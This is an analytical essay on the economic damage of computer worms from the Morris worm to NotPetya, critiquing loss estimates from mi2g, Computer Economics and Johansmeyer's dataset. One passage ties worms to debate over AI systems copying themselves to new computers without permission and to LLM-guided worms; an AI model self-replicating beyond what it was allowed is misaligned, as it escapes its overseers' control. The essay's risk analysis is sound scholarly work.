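# Has the damage of the worst computer worms grown with society's dependence on networks?

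## Computer worms and the claim that their worst damage has grown

A computer worm is a program that copies itself to other computers over a network. The Morris worm, written by a graduate student, was the first to disrupt the internet. In November 1988 it slowed or stopped thousands of machines at American universities and laboratories. Larger outbreaks followed, including NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to dozens of countries in June 2017. The White House estimated its cost at $10 billion.

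Between those two dates, businesses, hospitals and governments moved much of their work onto networked computers. A natural conclusion is that worms do more harm as societies depend more on their networks, and that the worst outbreak is still to come. Whether the record supports this depends on what the outbreaks cost, which is harder to establish than the familiar dollar figures suggest, and on how much we can learn about the worst future outbreak from the worst past one.

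### Worms, viruses, Trojan horses and faulty updates

The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which "tapeworms" live inside computers and spread between them. Researchers at Xerox PARC borrowed the name for programs they built a few years later to do useful work across cooperating machines. The usual definition comes from Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped fight the 1988 outbreak. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) wrote that a worm can run by itself and can pass a fully working copy of itself to other machines. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, a memo to the engineers who ran the network, noted that a worm also uses up its host's resources. A worm can therefore do damage even if its author gave it nothing destructive to do.

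A virus, by contrast, is code that inserts itself into another program and runs only when that program runs. It usually needs a person to start the infected program or carry it to another machine. In popular use, "virus" covers worms too. The auditors of the US Congress, then called the General Accounting Office, followed that usage in the title of their report on the 1988 worm outbreak, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). A footnote explains that worms spread on their own while viruses need human help, usually unwitting, and that the report uses "virus" "in deference to popular use". The report also notes that the effects can be identical.

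A Trojan horse is a program that looks like something the user wants and does its harm once the user runs it. It need not copy itself. ILOVEYOU in 2000 and SoBig in 2003 fall between Trojan horses and worms. They arrived as email attachments and mailed themselves onward once a recipient opened them. Fifteen years after the Morris worm, Spafford classed both as nearer to Trojan horses in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, because someone had to open them. Under the wider definition at the start of this section, they are worms, since they copy themselves over a network, even though a user must open each copy first. A strict definition would exclude several of the largest loss estimates in circulation, which are for outbreaks spread by email.

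A faulty software update can make machines fail in many countries on the same morning, much as a worm can. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed their computers. There was no attacker, and the update did not copy itself. Each machine received it from the supplier, so the failure could reach only computers that ran CrowdStrike's product. Loss figures often mix the two kinds of event. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, assembled the losses from 24 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998, meaning events with many victims and at least $800 million of loss in 2025 dollars. The list includes the CrowdStrike failure at $1.7 billion, a figure he chose from estimates of $1 billion to $5.4 billion. Several other entries are not worms either, so anyone using his data to trace the history of worms has to separate them out first.

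### The Morris worm

In 1988 the internet was a research network of more than 60,000 computers, up from about 20,000 in early 1987. Its users were mostly scientists who exchanged email and files. Nobody ran the whole network, and each university or laboratory looked after its own machines, often through a researcher who did the job part-time.

On the evening of 2 November Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread between machines through flaws in common software and weak passwords. A jury later convicted him, and he received three years of probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. The Second Circuit, which upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), wrote that he aimed to demonstrate poor security and meant the program to take up little computing time and attract no notice. Spafford is more cautious about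 his motive, because Morris never explained himself in public and the program had no mechanism to stop its own spread.

The worm was noticed because Morris underestimated how often it would return to the same computers. It checked whether a copy was already running on a machine and normally left such machines alone. Morris feared that administrators would learn to fake the answer, so he had the worm install itself anyway about one time in seven. At that rate, a machine reached seventy times would collect about ten surplus copies, and one computer at the University of Chicago logged over 225 attempts in a single night. Each copy took processor time from ordinary work. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine climbed to 100 within an hour, against a normal level below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed. At Purdue, the machines were so slow that Spafford could not read the mail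 that would have told him what was happening. An anonymous warning that Morris arranged through a friend at Harvard went undelivered for more than a day.

The worm did not delete files, alter data or intercept mail, because Morris had included no code to do so. GAO described the main loss as processing and staff time. Programmers at Berkeley published interim countermeasures within twelve hours of the worm's first discovery. Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release, but some stayed disconnected for more than three weeks because their staff no longer trusted their systems.

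The number of machines the worm infected is uncertain. Newspapers reported 6,000, or a tenth of the internet, and people still repeat that figure. GAO traced it to MIT, where staff reportedly estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of their own computers; someone then applied that share to the entire network. But the worm could run on only two families of computer, and sites differed in how many of these they owned. A Harvard researcher who polled users over the internet estimated 1,000 to 3,000 machines, or roughly 2 to 5 percent of the total. Spafford later gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. Ten percent is therefore the top of the plausible range.

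The economic loss, meaning the total cost to everyone affected, is even less certain. Nobody made an official estimate. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per installation. Two large government laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, reported higher losses of $72,500 and $100,000, mostly for staff time. The same Harvard researcher estimated the national loss at $100,000 to $10 million. The low end cannot be right if the laboratories counted correctly, because their losses alone total $172,500.

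Two weeks after the outbreak, John McAfee, who directed an association of 11 companies that sold anti-virus programs, gave reporters a much larger estimate of at least $97 million, which he called conservative. The Los Angeles Times' *Damage From Computer Virus Set at $97 Million* lists $29.4 million for lost productivity and $41.5 million for computer downtime among the losses. McAfee's claim that 90 percent of the networks closed for an average of 16 hours conflicts with his claim that half of all networks were down for 36 hours or more, which would make that average at least 20 hours. He also counted 85,000 affected systems, although GAO estimated that the whole network had a little over 60,000.

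Still, his general approach was defensible. He counted the cost of machines that stood idle because their owners had disconnected them, including many that the worm never reached, and an idle machine is a real loss to the person who needed it. This is a large part of why his total comes to about $16,000 per infected computer, while the top of the Harvard range comes to under $1,700. A total in the low millions probably fits the reports from individual sites best. Reaching the tens of millions requires pricing every idle hour in full, which overstates the harm wherever people did the same work a few days later.

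The figures have grown in retelling. *Throwback Attack*, an article in the trade magazine Control Engineering, attributes to GAO an estimate of $10 million to $100 million, but the range GAO printed ended at $10 million and came from the Harvard researcher. Scott Shackelford, who teaches business law and chairs the cybersecurity program at Indiana University, wrote that the worm infected tens of thousands of systems, "about 10 percent" of the internet, but 10 percent was about 6,000 systems.

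### The argument from the record, and its rival

People now cite computer worms when they debate the risk that AI systems might copy themselves to new computers without permission. Those who expect serious harm point out that a student lost control of a worm within hours, even though the program had no intelligence. Others, who expect the risk to be manageable, note that people contained the same outbreaks and ordinary life resumed.

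The pessimistic reading has four premises, though writers seldom set them out together:

1. Peak damage, the economic loss from the worst outbreak of a given period, rose from the Morris worm to NotPetya.
2. Growing dependence caused the rise. Dependence here means how much economic activity stops or slows when networked computers fail.
3. Worm losses are heavy-tailed: very large outbreaks are rare, yet common enough to dominate the total, so the worst one so far is no ceiling.
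4. More capable self-copying programs, such as worms that use a language model to choose how to spread, will push the peak higher.

Versions of this argument predate current AI. In IT World Canada's *One worm could disable the Internet*, Mark Zajicek, who worked at the emergency response center founded after the Morris outbreak, calculated that an attack on a tenth of the internet's hosts would by then disable more than five million machines. The article warned of a possible global social and financial crisis. In *What the world's first cyber attack has taught us about cybersecurity*, Shackelford wrote that the internet had more than 20 billion connected devices and was "not much more secure" than in 1988, and warned that a successor to Morris could do untold damage.

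NotPetya appears to have done far more damage than Morris, even after inflation. The $10 billion estimate for NotPetya is a thousand times the top of the Harvard range for Morris and about a hundred times McAfee's figure, while American consumer prices only roughly doubled in between. But these two worms alone do not establish a trend, and Johansmeyer's estimates for some outbreaks of 2003 and 2004 are several times his estimate for NotPetya. If those estimates are even roughly right, damage peaked early and then fell.

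The causal premise has a different weakness, which is that other things changed along with dependence. Machines became more numerous, as Zajicek's calculation assumes, and more alike. Spafford credited the variety of operating systems in 1988 with limiting the Morris worm to at most a tenth of the internet, and thought the much more uniform population of 2003 was more exposed. Security specialists interviewed for eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) disagreed about this. Some believed the internet had become too varied for one worm to take down a tenth of it, while Mark Rasch, who had prosecuted Morris, thought it was as vulnerable as ever. A worm that infects more computers causes greater losses even if each owner depends on his computer no more than before. To show that dependence drove the losses, one has to separate its effect from the effects of the machines' number and similarity.

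The argument's second and third premises also offer competing explanations for the rise. If losses are heavy-tailed, a longer period of observation will tend to include larger outbreaks even if society hasn't changed, much as a longer record of river levels tends to include a higher flood. Both premises can be true, but the rise alone is then weak evidence that dependence has increased the damage.

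Others conclude from the same outbreaks that no worm in almost four decades has done lasting damage to a society. Johansmeyer offers the most data for this view. He sees no attack in 25 years that changed the world or a society, and considers the earlier Morris worm too small to matter for economic security. Fourteen of his 24 events fall between 1998 and 2004, and he reads the decline in frequency and severity since then as a sign that defenses matured along with the internet economy. Natural disasters regularly cost more, and societies absorb them. He grants that something far worse could still come but judges it much less likely than people fear. He has little faith in projections such as those commissioned by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, because they extrapolate so far from limited data. Those projections run from $243 billion to over $1 trillion for an attack that blacks out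 the northeastern United States, and to $3.5 trillion over five years for one on the global financial system.

He admits that his own evidence is thin too. Many of his figures come from popular articles with no stated method, and he describes one of his selections as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". But security companies and publishers gain from alarming numbers, so if the estimates are wrong, they are probably too high. That would support his argument, because the true losses would be even easier to absorb.

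The rival reading cannot easily account for the part that luck and restraint played. The Morris worm did not harm data because Morris left out a few changes that, according to experts whom GAO consulted, would have let it erase files across the network or alter them unseen for weeks. Keith Bostic, who fought the worm at Berkeley, also told eWeek that it could have been a lot worse. If the mild outcome owed more to Morris's choices than to any limit on what worms can do, it offers little reassurance about a worm whose author chooses otherwise. NotPetya is better evidence for the optimists, since it was designed to destroy data and did, and the affected economies still recovered, but it is a single case.

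## What a damage figure counts and who produced it

Optimists and pessimists both argue from dollar figures, but few of those figures came with an explanation of how they were calculated. The economic loss from a worm is the sum of many small costs that nobody records in one place, so anyone who publishes a total has to decide which costs to include and estimate how many victims bore them.

### Which costs go into a total

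Suppose a worm stops a company's computers for two days. The company pays technicians to clean the machines and restore files. Its employees work slowly or not at all, and some customers buy elsewhere. The company may also pay a ransom if the attacker has locked its files and demands one. Suppliers and customers may lose money too, even if the worm never infected their own machines, and these losses are called spillover loss.

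*The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a review by the US Congress's research service, found no standard method for measuring the cost of an attack. Clean-up is the easiest part to measure because it is mostly labor and materials. Even there, a company that brings forward a planned upgrade after an attack has to decide whether to count it as a cost of the worm. Lost sales depend on whether customers come back the following week or stay with a competitor. Lost working time is even harder to measure. The company would have paid the wages anyway, so its real loss is the work its staff would have done in those hours, which each company values differently. Much of the gap between the low and high estimates for the Morris worm came from lost working time.

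A ransom is easy to count if the victim admits paying it. But it moves money from the victim to the attacker without destroying anything, so a worldwide damage total could reasonably leave it out.

Estimators usually leave out damage to reputation, lawsuits, and higher borrowing costs and insurance premiums, some of which appear months later. They also usually leave out harm to a victim's suppliers and customers. Cashell and colleagues point out that this harm does not appear as a cost in the victim's own accounts, though it can matter a great deal to a government. They thought economists were far from being able to measure disruption that spread from one linked computer to the next.

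### Code Red, item by item

Computer Economics, a consulting firm in Carlsbad, California, published one of the few damage estimates that come with a breakdown. It put the loss from Code Red, which spread among web servers in the summer of 2001, at $2.6 billion, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Of this, $1.1 billion was for clean-up, which meant repairing infected systems and inspecting more than 8 million servers to see whether they needed patches. The other $1.5 billion was for lost productivity among computer users, support staff, helpdesks and IT departments, along with an unspecified effect on customers.

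The clean-up half is believable. Spread over 8 million servers, $1.1 billion is less than $140 each, or a few hours of a technician's time. Much of the work was presumably precautionary, on servers the worm had not infected, so this half depends heavily on how many administrators checked their machines.

The productivity half is harder to judge because the breakdown omits the number of workers and hours. IT staff also seem to appear in both halves, as clean-up for the hours they spent on repairs and as lost productivity for the ordinary work they put off. Unless the firm corrected for this, adding the halves counts the same hours twice.

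Computer Economics estimated damage with a model rather than by adding up victims' actual bills. According to Cashell and colleagues, it collected data from its clients and other organizations, along with surveys and security companies' reports. It used these to set benchmarks for clean-up, lost productivity and lost revenue, which it then scaled up to the world. As of September 2003, it estimated Code Red's damage at $2.75 billion. The method gives a plausible order of magnitude for a worm whose reach the firm knew roughly, but the figure can be badly wrong if the firm misjudged the number of victims.

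### mi2g and its critics

Most of the very large figures for the worms of 2002 to 2004 come from mi2g, a London security company. Its estimate for MyDoom, an email worm of January 2004, kept rising. Loose Wire Blog's *It was bound to happen, and it always pays to be first* recorded $400 million on 27 January, double that later the same day, $3 billion the next day and $19 billion the day after. By the following Sunday the estimate was $38.5 billion, which Network Computing reported alongside mi2g's $37.1 billion for SoBig. Later in February, according to The Irish Times' *Hackers are still wreaking havoc with MyDoom virus*, mi2g had raised it to between $61.8 billion and $75.61 billion. Most later writers repeat the earlier $38.5 billion, sometimes rounded to $38 billion.

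Criticism of the company began well before MyDoom. In November 2002 the security consultant Richard Forno asked in his essay *Security Through Soundbyte* how anyone could forecast the cost of "covert" attacks that the victims had not noticed. He pointed out that the firm had run web portals such as Carlounge.com before it turned to security in 1999, and that alarming numbers helped sell its products. In the same month The Register, an IT news site, published an article headlined "Why is mi2g so unpopular?". Johansmeyer quotes the article's accusation that the firm was spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt.

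Forno also wrote that mi2g put the damage from all digital attacks in 2002 at $33 billion to $40 billion. In the series that mi2g published in February 2004, which Cashell and colleagues reprint, that range is for 2001, and the range for 2002 is $110 billion to $130 billion. Either Forno mistook the year, or mi2g later roughly tripled its estimate for 2002, perhaps by widening what it counted.

When critics objected to the MyDoom figure, mi2g partly explained its method. A spokesperson told the Australian newspaper The Age, in an article that a forum user reposted under *Interesting take on "hysterical" virus cost estimates* (2004), that the firm sampled damage at some organizations and combined it with an estimate of the number of infected machines. It counted helpdesk support, overtime, outside contractors, lost business, clogged bandwidth, lower productivity, managers' time, recovery and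 software upgrades. It left out harm to brands, so it thought the true loss could be higher. To support the scale of its estimate, it mentioned one large London firm that had closed its offices for a couple of days. In an email to Loose Wire Blog, mi2g added that its model grew out of work for insurers at Lloyd's of London, and that damage estimates were "not an exact science at all" but worked well as a relative indicator. It also wrote to The Register's *Counting the cost of cybergeddon*, calling an article there misleading. But it kept the model private, and Cashell and colleagues concluded that outside researchers could not evaluate it.

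Vmyths' *Absurd MyDoom damage values* (2004), an alert from a site that campaigned against virus scares, compared the $38.5 billion with 40 percent of the damage to New York on 11 September 2001. The comparison shows that the figure is large but not that it is wrong, since small costs to hundreds of millions of people can add up. On the Full Disclosure security mailing list, Kletnieks (2004) supposed that 200 million people received the worm's emails or the automatic replies to them, lost half an hour each, and earned $10 an hour, which comes to $1 billion. With the same number of people and the same wage, each person would have had to lose more than 19 hours for the total to reach $38.5 billion.

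Computer Economics estimated MyDoom's damage at about $4 billion, according to iTnews' *MyDoom rings up $4 billion in damage*. The same report cites the security company Network Associates' estimate of 500,000 infected PCs. On that count, Computer Economics' total comes to $8,000 per infected PC and mi2g's to $77,000. Both firms must have attributed most of the loss to people who only received the emails, and nobody had a good count of those people or of their lost time.

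Techdirt's *Anti-Virus Firm Admits MyDoom Impact Exaggerated* (2004) reported that TruSecure, another security company, believed many had overstated MyDoom's damage, though it insisted the worm had done plenty. Journalists still kept printing mi2g's estimates, and Techdirt's *More Virus Industry Overhype On Damage Numbers* (2004) complained that none of them seemed to ask how the firm had reached them. In January 2004 Reuters quoted an employee of the antivirus company Trend Micro in Singapore, who put the cost of virus attacks in 2003 at $55 billion. One company spokesman told Vmyths that this was wrong, and another that Trend Micro did not collect the data to calculate it. Techdirt's *Follow The Virus Cost Urban Myth* (2004) reported that the story and the number spread anyway.

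Cashell and colleagues list both firms' estimates for ten outbreaks. The table below adds the value Johansmeyer chose for each outbreak in his 2026 dataset. All amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Outbreak | mi2g | Computer Economics | Johansmeyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa (1999) | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.3 |
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | 8.75 | 8.75 | 15 |
| Code Red (2001) | 2.62 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
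| SirCam (2001) | 2.27 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Nimda (2001) | 0.68 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| BadTrans (2002) | 0.68 | 0.40 | not included |
| Bugbear (2002) | 2.70 | 0.50 | not included |
| Klez (2002) | 14.89 | 0.75 | 18.9 |
| Slammer (2003) | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1 |
| SoBig (2003) | 30.91 | 1.10 | 37 |

Damage estimates from mi2g and Computer Economics differ 28-fold for SoBig and 20-fold for Klez. Cashell and colleagues suggest that the firms used different models, or that one treated as a single episode what the other split into several. Such differences might explain a factor of two or three, but hardly 28. The firms also disagree about relative damage, so mi2g's defense of its figures as a relative indicator does not hold up here. By mi2g's count, SoBig cost three and a half times as much as ILOVEYOU, while by Computer Economics' count it cost an eighth as much.

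Close agreement between the two firms' estimates is only modestly reassuring. Their figures for ILOVEYOU match to the last digit, which looks more like borrowing than independent measurement.

The sources also disagree about the trend. Between 1997 and 2003 the yearly cost of attacks roughly doubled in a survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, quadrupled according to Computer Economics, and rose a hundredfold according to mi2g. The three did not measure quite the same thing, since mi2g included hacking and spam, but anyone judging how much damage grew in those years has to choose between them first.

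### WannaCry, NotPetya and CrowdStrike

After mi2g's heyday, most of the well-known numbers came from governments and firms that model risk for insurers. One of these firms, Cyence, estimated that WannaCry, a worm that locked files for ransom in May 2017, cost $4 billion. Johansmeyer traces the figure to a CBS News report dated four days after the outbreak began, with a headline about losses that "could reach" $4 billion. Later writers left out the "could". He finds the same number in every source he has for WannaCry, so it has had no independent check.

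Nearly everyone uses the White House's estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya's damage. Johansmeyer considers it the most credible estimate, though he names no method behind it and complains of hyperbole in the government's announcement. His evidence for a narrow range is weaker than it appears. He discarded two of five estimates as outliers, which left three between $8 billion and $10 billion. He made the $8 billion estimate himself, off the cuff, at an insurance workshop. Since the three average $9.3 billion, the other two must both be $10 billion.

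The two outliers were the ends of a range from a model that Jonathan Welburn and Aaron Strong of the Rand Corporation published in *Risk Analysis* in 2022. Johansmeyer reports that they put NotPetya's loss between $3 billion and $57 billion, and he objects that their method is fluid and the range questionably wide. But a wide range is reasonable when few victims publish their losses, and the White House gave no range for its $10 billion figure. Until someone explains how the government arrived at that figure, it is best read as a rough center, with the true loss possibly a third as large or several times larger.

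Professional estimates can still differ widely, as they did for the CrowdStrike failure. Parametrix, which also models cyber risk, put the loss at $5.4 billion, while Cyence gave a range of $1 billion to $3 billion with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer preferred Cyence's estimate, partly because the higher figure would make the failure more costly than WannaCry after inflation. That reasoning is close to circular, because his figure for WannaCry also comes from Cyence.

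His better reason is that insurers told him the total loss was not far above what they had insured, and most estimates of the insured loss lay between $300 million and $1.5 billion. The disagreement is over how much of the loss insurance covered. If it covered about a tenth, which is one published estimate of how much cyber risk companies insure, an insured loss of $500 million implies a total near Parametrix's. Cyence's best estimate implies that insurance covered nearly a third.

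### How Johansmeyer built his dataset

Johansmeyer's list is the only attempt to put these figures on a common basis, and he built it largely from web searches. He started with 16 events from his earlier work, found articles that listed costly cyber attacks, and searched for more estimates of each event. An earlier version had 21 events, and the 2026 paper has 24, with 93 estimates from 20 sources. Eight of the sources are popular "worst viruses ever" lists or similar articles, which he calls listicles. He considers a transcript of a congressional hearing little better, because the witness only cited published estimates. An HP article he used warns that most virus costs online come from a single source, and he doubts that HP's own numbers are any different.

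He set the threshold at $800 million rather than $1 billion because that brought in two more events. He counts only events with many victims, which excludes costly attacks on a single company, such as the $1.4 billion breach at the credit bureau Equifax. The list may not be complete even by his own rule, because Bugbear and BadTrans would both qualify if he used mi2g's figures and adjusted them for inflation.

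He then sorted the events into four groups. Ten have only one estimate, or several that are practically identical, and he used those. Six, including Code Red and NotPetya, have several estimates that are fairly close together once he had set aside outliers. Seven have widely differing estimates, so he had to choose between them. The last group holds only the Chernobyl virus of 1998, whose one source gave a range from $250 million to "Several Billion". He chose $1 billion.

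His judgment matters most in the divergent group, which accounts for well over half the total. He generally picked the high estimate for the early outbreaks. For ILOVEYOU he took $15 billion because three of his nine estimates agreed on it, although mi2g and Computer Economics had both said $8.75 billion. For SoBig he chose $37 billion over a cluster of estimates at $30 billion because mi2g's was among the higher ones. For MyDoom he disregarded a range of $4 billion to $22 billion. He also called mi2g the only expert source for Klez, apparently unaware that Computer Economics had estimated its damage at $750 million. Among the recent events, he chose the low estimate for CrowdStrike and for MOVEit, a mass theft of data in 2023.

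Johansmeyer had good grounds for doubting the published estimates of MOVEit's damage, which ranged from $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion. They came from multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard $165 each. When he tested this method on two victims, it implied a loss of $198 million for the reinsurer Wilton Re, nearly 80 percent of a year's premium, and the same loss for the software company Nuance, which had lost $90 million to NotPetya. Insurers he consulted agreed that the total MOVEit loss was under $1 billion. But he could not test the damage figures for the early worms in a similar way. Most insurers at that time excluded cyber attacks from standard policies, as Cashell and colleagues note, so there was little insured loss to compare with.

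In his dataset, Johansmeyer cut the recent figures after checking them but left the early ones unchanged. His estimates for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen all follow mi2g's and make up about 57 percent of his $356 billion total. Using Computer Economics' figures for just SoBig, MyDoom and Klez would lower the total to about $182 billion. He knows that others criticized mi2g, but he puzzlingly treats the criticism as perhaps the best sign of mi2g's credibility. Exaggerated early figures would not weaken his claim that societies can absorb the damage, but they would undermine his claim that damage has declined, because they would produce a decline by themselves.

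The paper also has some less important errors. Melissa appears as $1.3 billion in two of his tables and $2.3 billion in another. Nimda is $1.5 billion where he explains his choice and $1.1 billion in the final table. In both cases the inflation-adjusted value in the final table matches the figure he meant to use, so these look like copying errors. The subtotals for his four groups add up to $378 billion, $22 billion more than the sum of the individual events. He also seems to adjust for inflation at a flat 3 percent a year, the rate in his earlier versions. That nearly doubles a loss from 2003, whereas American consumer prices rose by roughly three-quarters, so it again slightly favors the early worms. An earlier article of his gives the cost of the four events of 2023 and 2024 as "$810 billion", evidently $8–10 billion with the dash missing.

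To his credit, he lists his sources and invites others to choose differently. Nobody could do that with mi2g's model.

### Which way the errors run

Both mi2g and Computer Economics sold security services, so alarming figures were good for business. Cashell and colleagues describe some evidence of this, a study of 66 security breaches between 1996 and 2001 in which the shares of computer security firms rose 1.4 percent relative to other firms after a victim announced an attack.

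Victims, by contrast, have reasons to hide attacks. Disclosing one can frighten investors and customers, invite lawsuits and reveal weak defenses to other attackers, and an IT manager may hide a breach from his own bosses to keep his job. When the Census Bureau tested a survey on computer security, fewer than half the companies replied. Victims who are willing to answer often cannot put a number on their losses. In the 2003 survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, 75 percent of the 530 respondents reported financial losses, but only 47 percent could quantify them.

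Share prices also point to hidden costs. In several studies, companies lost 1 to 5 percent of their market value in the days after an attack became public, or $50 million to $200 million for an average company on the New York Stock Exchange. Some economists infer that firms badly underestimate how much trust and reputation they lose in a breach. But the studies mostly covered attacks aimed at particular companies and followed prices for only a few days, so they don't show whether the drop lasted or whether a worm that hits everyone at once would have the same effect.

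For the email worms, exaggeration was probably a larger error than underreporting. If the survey respondents who could not quantify their losses had lost as much on average as those who could, the true total would be about 60 percent above the reported one. The estimates for SoBig, by contrast, differ by a factor of 28. A worldwide estimate also depends on how many victims the estimator assumes, and a mistake in that number can be many times larger than the error from underreporting. The published figures for Klez and SoBig support little more than a range from about $1 billion to tens of billions, and the true losses were more likely in the lower part of it. Estimates for MyDoom range from roughly $4 billion to $75 billion, and calculations of lost time suggest the low end is more likely.

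Estimates of the damage from Code Red, Melissa and Slammer mostly agree to within a third, but this may be partly because some were copied from others, and an error of a factor of two or three would not be surprising. The usual figure for NotPetya could most easily be too low, because its victims included large companies on which many others relied, and nobody has shown that the White House counted those other companies' losses.

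## The worst outbreaks in order, and whether the record rose

The pessimistic argument begins with the claim that peak damage rose from the Morris worm to NotPetya. A simple test is to take the outbreaks in order and track the largest loss from any worm up to that point. This record can only rise or stay level, so what matters is when it rose and whether it was still rising in 2017.

The table lists the Morris worm and the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's dataset, with losses in billions of dollars. The third column gives the lowest and highest published estimates, including those from mi2g and Computer Economics that he overlooked or set aside. The fourth gives the loss he selected, except for the Morris worm, which he leaves out. Its row uses $10 million, the top of the Harvard researcher's range. The last two columns convert the selected loss to 2025 dollars, first at the flat 3 percent a year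 he uses and then by the US consumer price index.

| Worm | Year | Published estimates | Selected loss | 2025 dollars, at 3 percent a year | 2025 dollars, by consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | 0.0001–0.097 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Melissa | 1999 | 0.08–1.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 7.7–15 | 15 | 32.3 | 28 |
| Code Red | 2001 | 2–2.75 | 2.25 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| SirCam | 2001 | 0.75–2.27 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
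| Nimda | 2001 | 0.64–1.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Klez | 2001 | 0.75–19.8 | 18.9 | 39.6 | 34 |
| Slammer | 2003 | 0.75–1.25 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Yaha | 2003 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 21.7 | 19 |
| SoBig | 2003 | 1.1–37.1 | 37 | 73 | 65 |
| Swen | 2003 | 9.15–10.4 | 9.2 | 18.1 | 16 |
| Mimail | 2003 | 8.85 | 8.9 | 17.5 | 16 |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 4–75.6 | 38 | 72.8 | 65 |
| Sasser | 2004 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 16 |
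| Conficker | 2008 | 9–9.1 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 14 |
| WannaCry | 2017 | 4–8 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| NotPetya | 2017 | 3–57 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

Five outbreaks in about five years set new damage records, not adjusted for inflation: Melissa ($1.3 billion), ILOVEYOU ($15 billion), Klez ($18.9 billion), SoBig ($37 billion) and MyDoom ($38 billion). No later worm in the dataset, which runs to 2024, exceeded MyDoom. Cashell and colleagues date Klez to 2002 rather than 2001, but that does not change the order of the records.

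Adjusted for inflation, the last new record came a year earlier, because SoBig's damage comes to $73.0 billion and MyDoom's to $72.8 billion. In an earlier version of the dataset, in 2023 dollars, Johansmeyer had MyDoom ahead by $66.6 billion to $65.2 billion. The order probably changed because he raised his unadjusted figure for SoBig from about $36 billion to $37 billion. If the adjustment uses consumer prices, the two worms tie. Published estimates for each worm differ by tens of billions of dollars, so we can't tell from these figures which was worse.

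### From Morris to ILOVEYOU

The early rise is the most certain part of the record. Johansmeyer's damage figure for ILOVEYOU is 1,500 times the $10 million for Morris, or about 1,000 times after adjusting for inflation between 1988 and 2000.

The loss rose from the Morris worm to ILOVEYOU whichever estimates are used, but the size of the increase depends heavily on them. Even with McAfee's figure of $97 million for the Morris worm and the lowest published figure of $7.7 billion for ILOVEYOU, the loss rose about 80-fold, or more than 50-fold after inflation.

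The FBI put Melissa's cost at $80 million, which Johansmeyer set aside as an outlier, while mi2g and Computer Economics both put it at about $1.1 billion, or 14 times as much. A harsher test is to assume that the FBI was right and that the two firms exaggerated ILOVEYOU's cost by the same factor, which would make it about $640 million instead of $8.75 billion. That is still more than six times McAfee's total for Morris, or more than four times after adjusting for inflation. So the worst loss grew at least severalfold between 1988 and 2000, and the better estimates suggest a rise of several hundredfold or more.

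It is unclear when in those twelve years the rise happened. Johansmeyer's list starts in 1998 and excludes outbreaks that cost less than $800 million in 2025 dollars. The 1990s may have had mid-sized outbreaks whose costs nobody added up, which would make the jump from Morris to Melissa look more sudden than it was.

### The record without mi2g's figures

After 2000 the record depends mostly on mi2g. Johansmeyer's figures for Klez, SoBig, Swen and MyDoom follow the company's estimates. His figures for Yaha and Mimail almost certainly do too, since each has only one estimate and his source list includes a November 2003 mi2g press release about Mimail. These six worms account for $243 billion of his $356 billion total.

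Without them, ILOVEYOU holds the record at $28 billion, adjusted for consumer prices. The next largest are Storm Worm at $16 billion, Conficker at $14 billion and NotPetya at $13 billion. On this reading, damage peaked in 2000, and the worst outbreaks since then did about half as much.

But $15 billion is a high estimate for ILOVEYOU. Both mi2g and Computer Economics estimated $8.75 billion, or about $16 billion in 2025 dollars, and the lowest estimate comes to about $14 billion. With either of these, ILOVEYOU, Storm Worm, Conficker and NotPetya all fall between $13 billion and $16 billion. The differences between them are smaller than the likely error in any one figure, so the record would have stayed roughly level from 2000 to 2017. Without adjusting for inflation, NotPetya would tie with Storm Worm for first place, at $10 billion each.

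This comparison leaves out six outbreaks. They caused losses, but a worm of 2003 or 2004 would have had to cost more than about $9 billion at the time to hold the record. Computer Economics put MyDoom at about $4 billion, SoBig at $1.1 billion and Klez at $750 million.

Removing the six mi2g figures also weakens the case that damage has declined. Johansmeyer finds that 82 percent of all losses in his dataset came from 1998 through 2004, but without those figures the share is 44 percent. His worst year, 2003, had more than $130 billion in losses, and all but Slammer's $2 billion came from worms with mi2g figures. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $18 billion in 2017. The true total for 2003 was surely more than $2 billion, but whether it was more than $18 billion is unknown.

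### How large NotPetya was

The estimates for NotPetya are uncertain enough to change the answer on their own. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) puts the damage between $3 billion and $57 billion using input-output analysis, which starts from tables of how much each industry buys from every other industry. If an attack stops one company, the model estimates how far output falls among its trading partners, and then among their trading partners.

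At $57 billion, NotPetya becomes the costliest worm on record. Adjusted for consumer prices, that is about $75 billion in 2025 dollars, against $65 billion each for SoBig and MyDoom. Adjusted at Johansmeyer's 3 percent a year, NotPetya leads SoBig by only about $1 billion. However, these comparisons use the top of the range for NotPetya and a selected figure for the other two. The top of mi2g's range for MyDoom was $75.6 billion at the time, or about $129 billion in 2025 dollars, so MyDoom keeps the record if both worms get their highest estimates. The estimates also differ in scope, since the model behind the NotPetya figure follows losses from company to company, while mi2g mainly counted costs to the organizations the worm reached.

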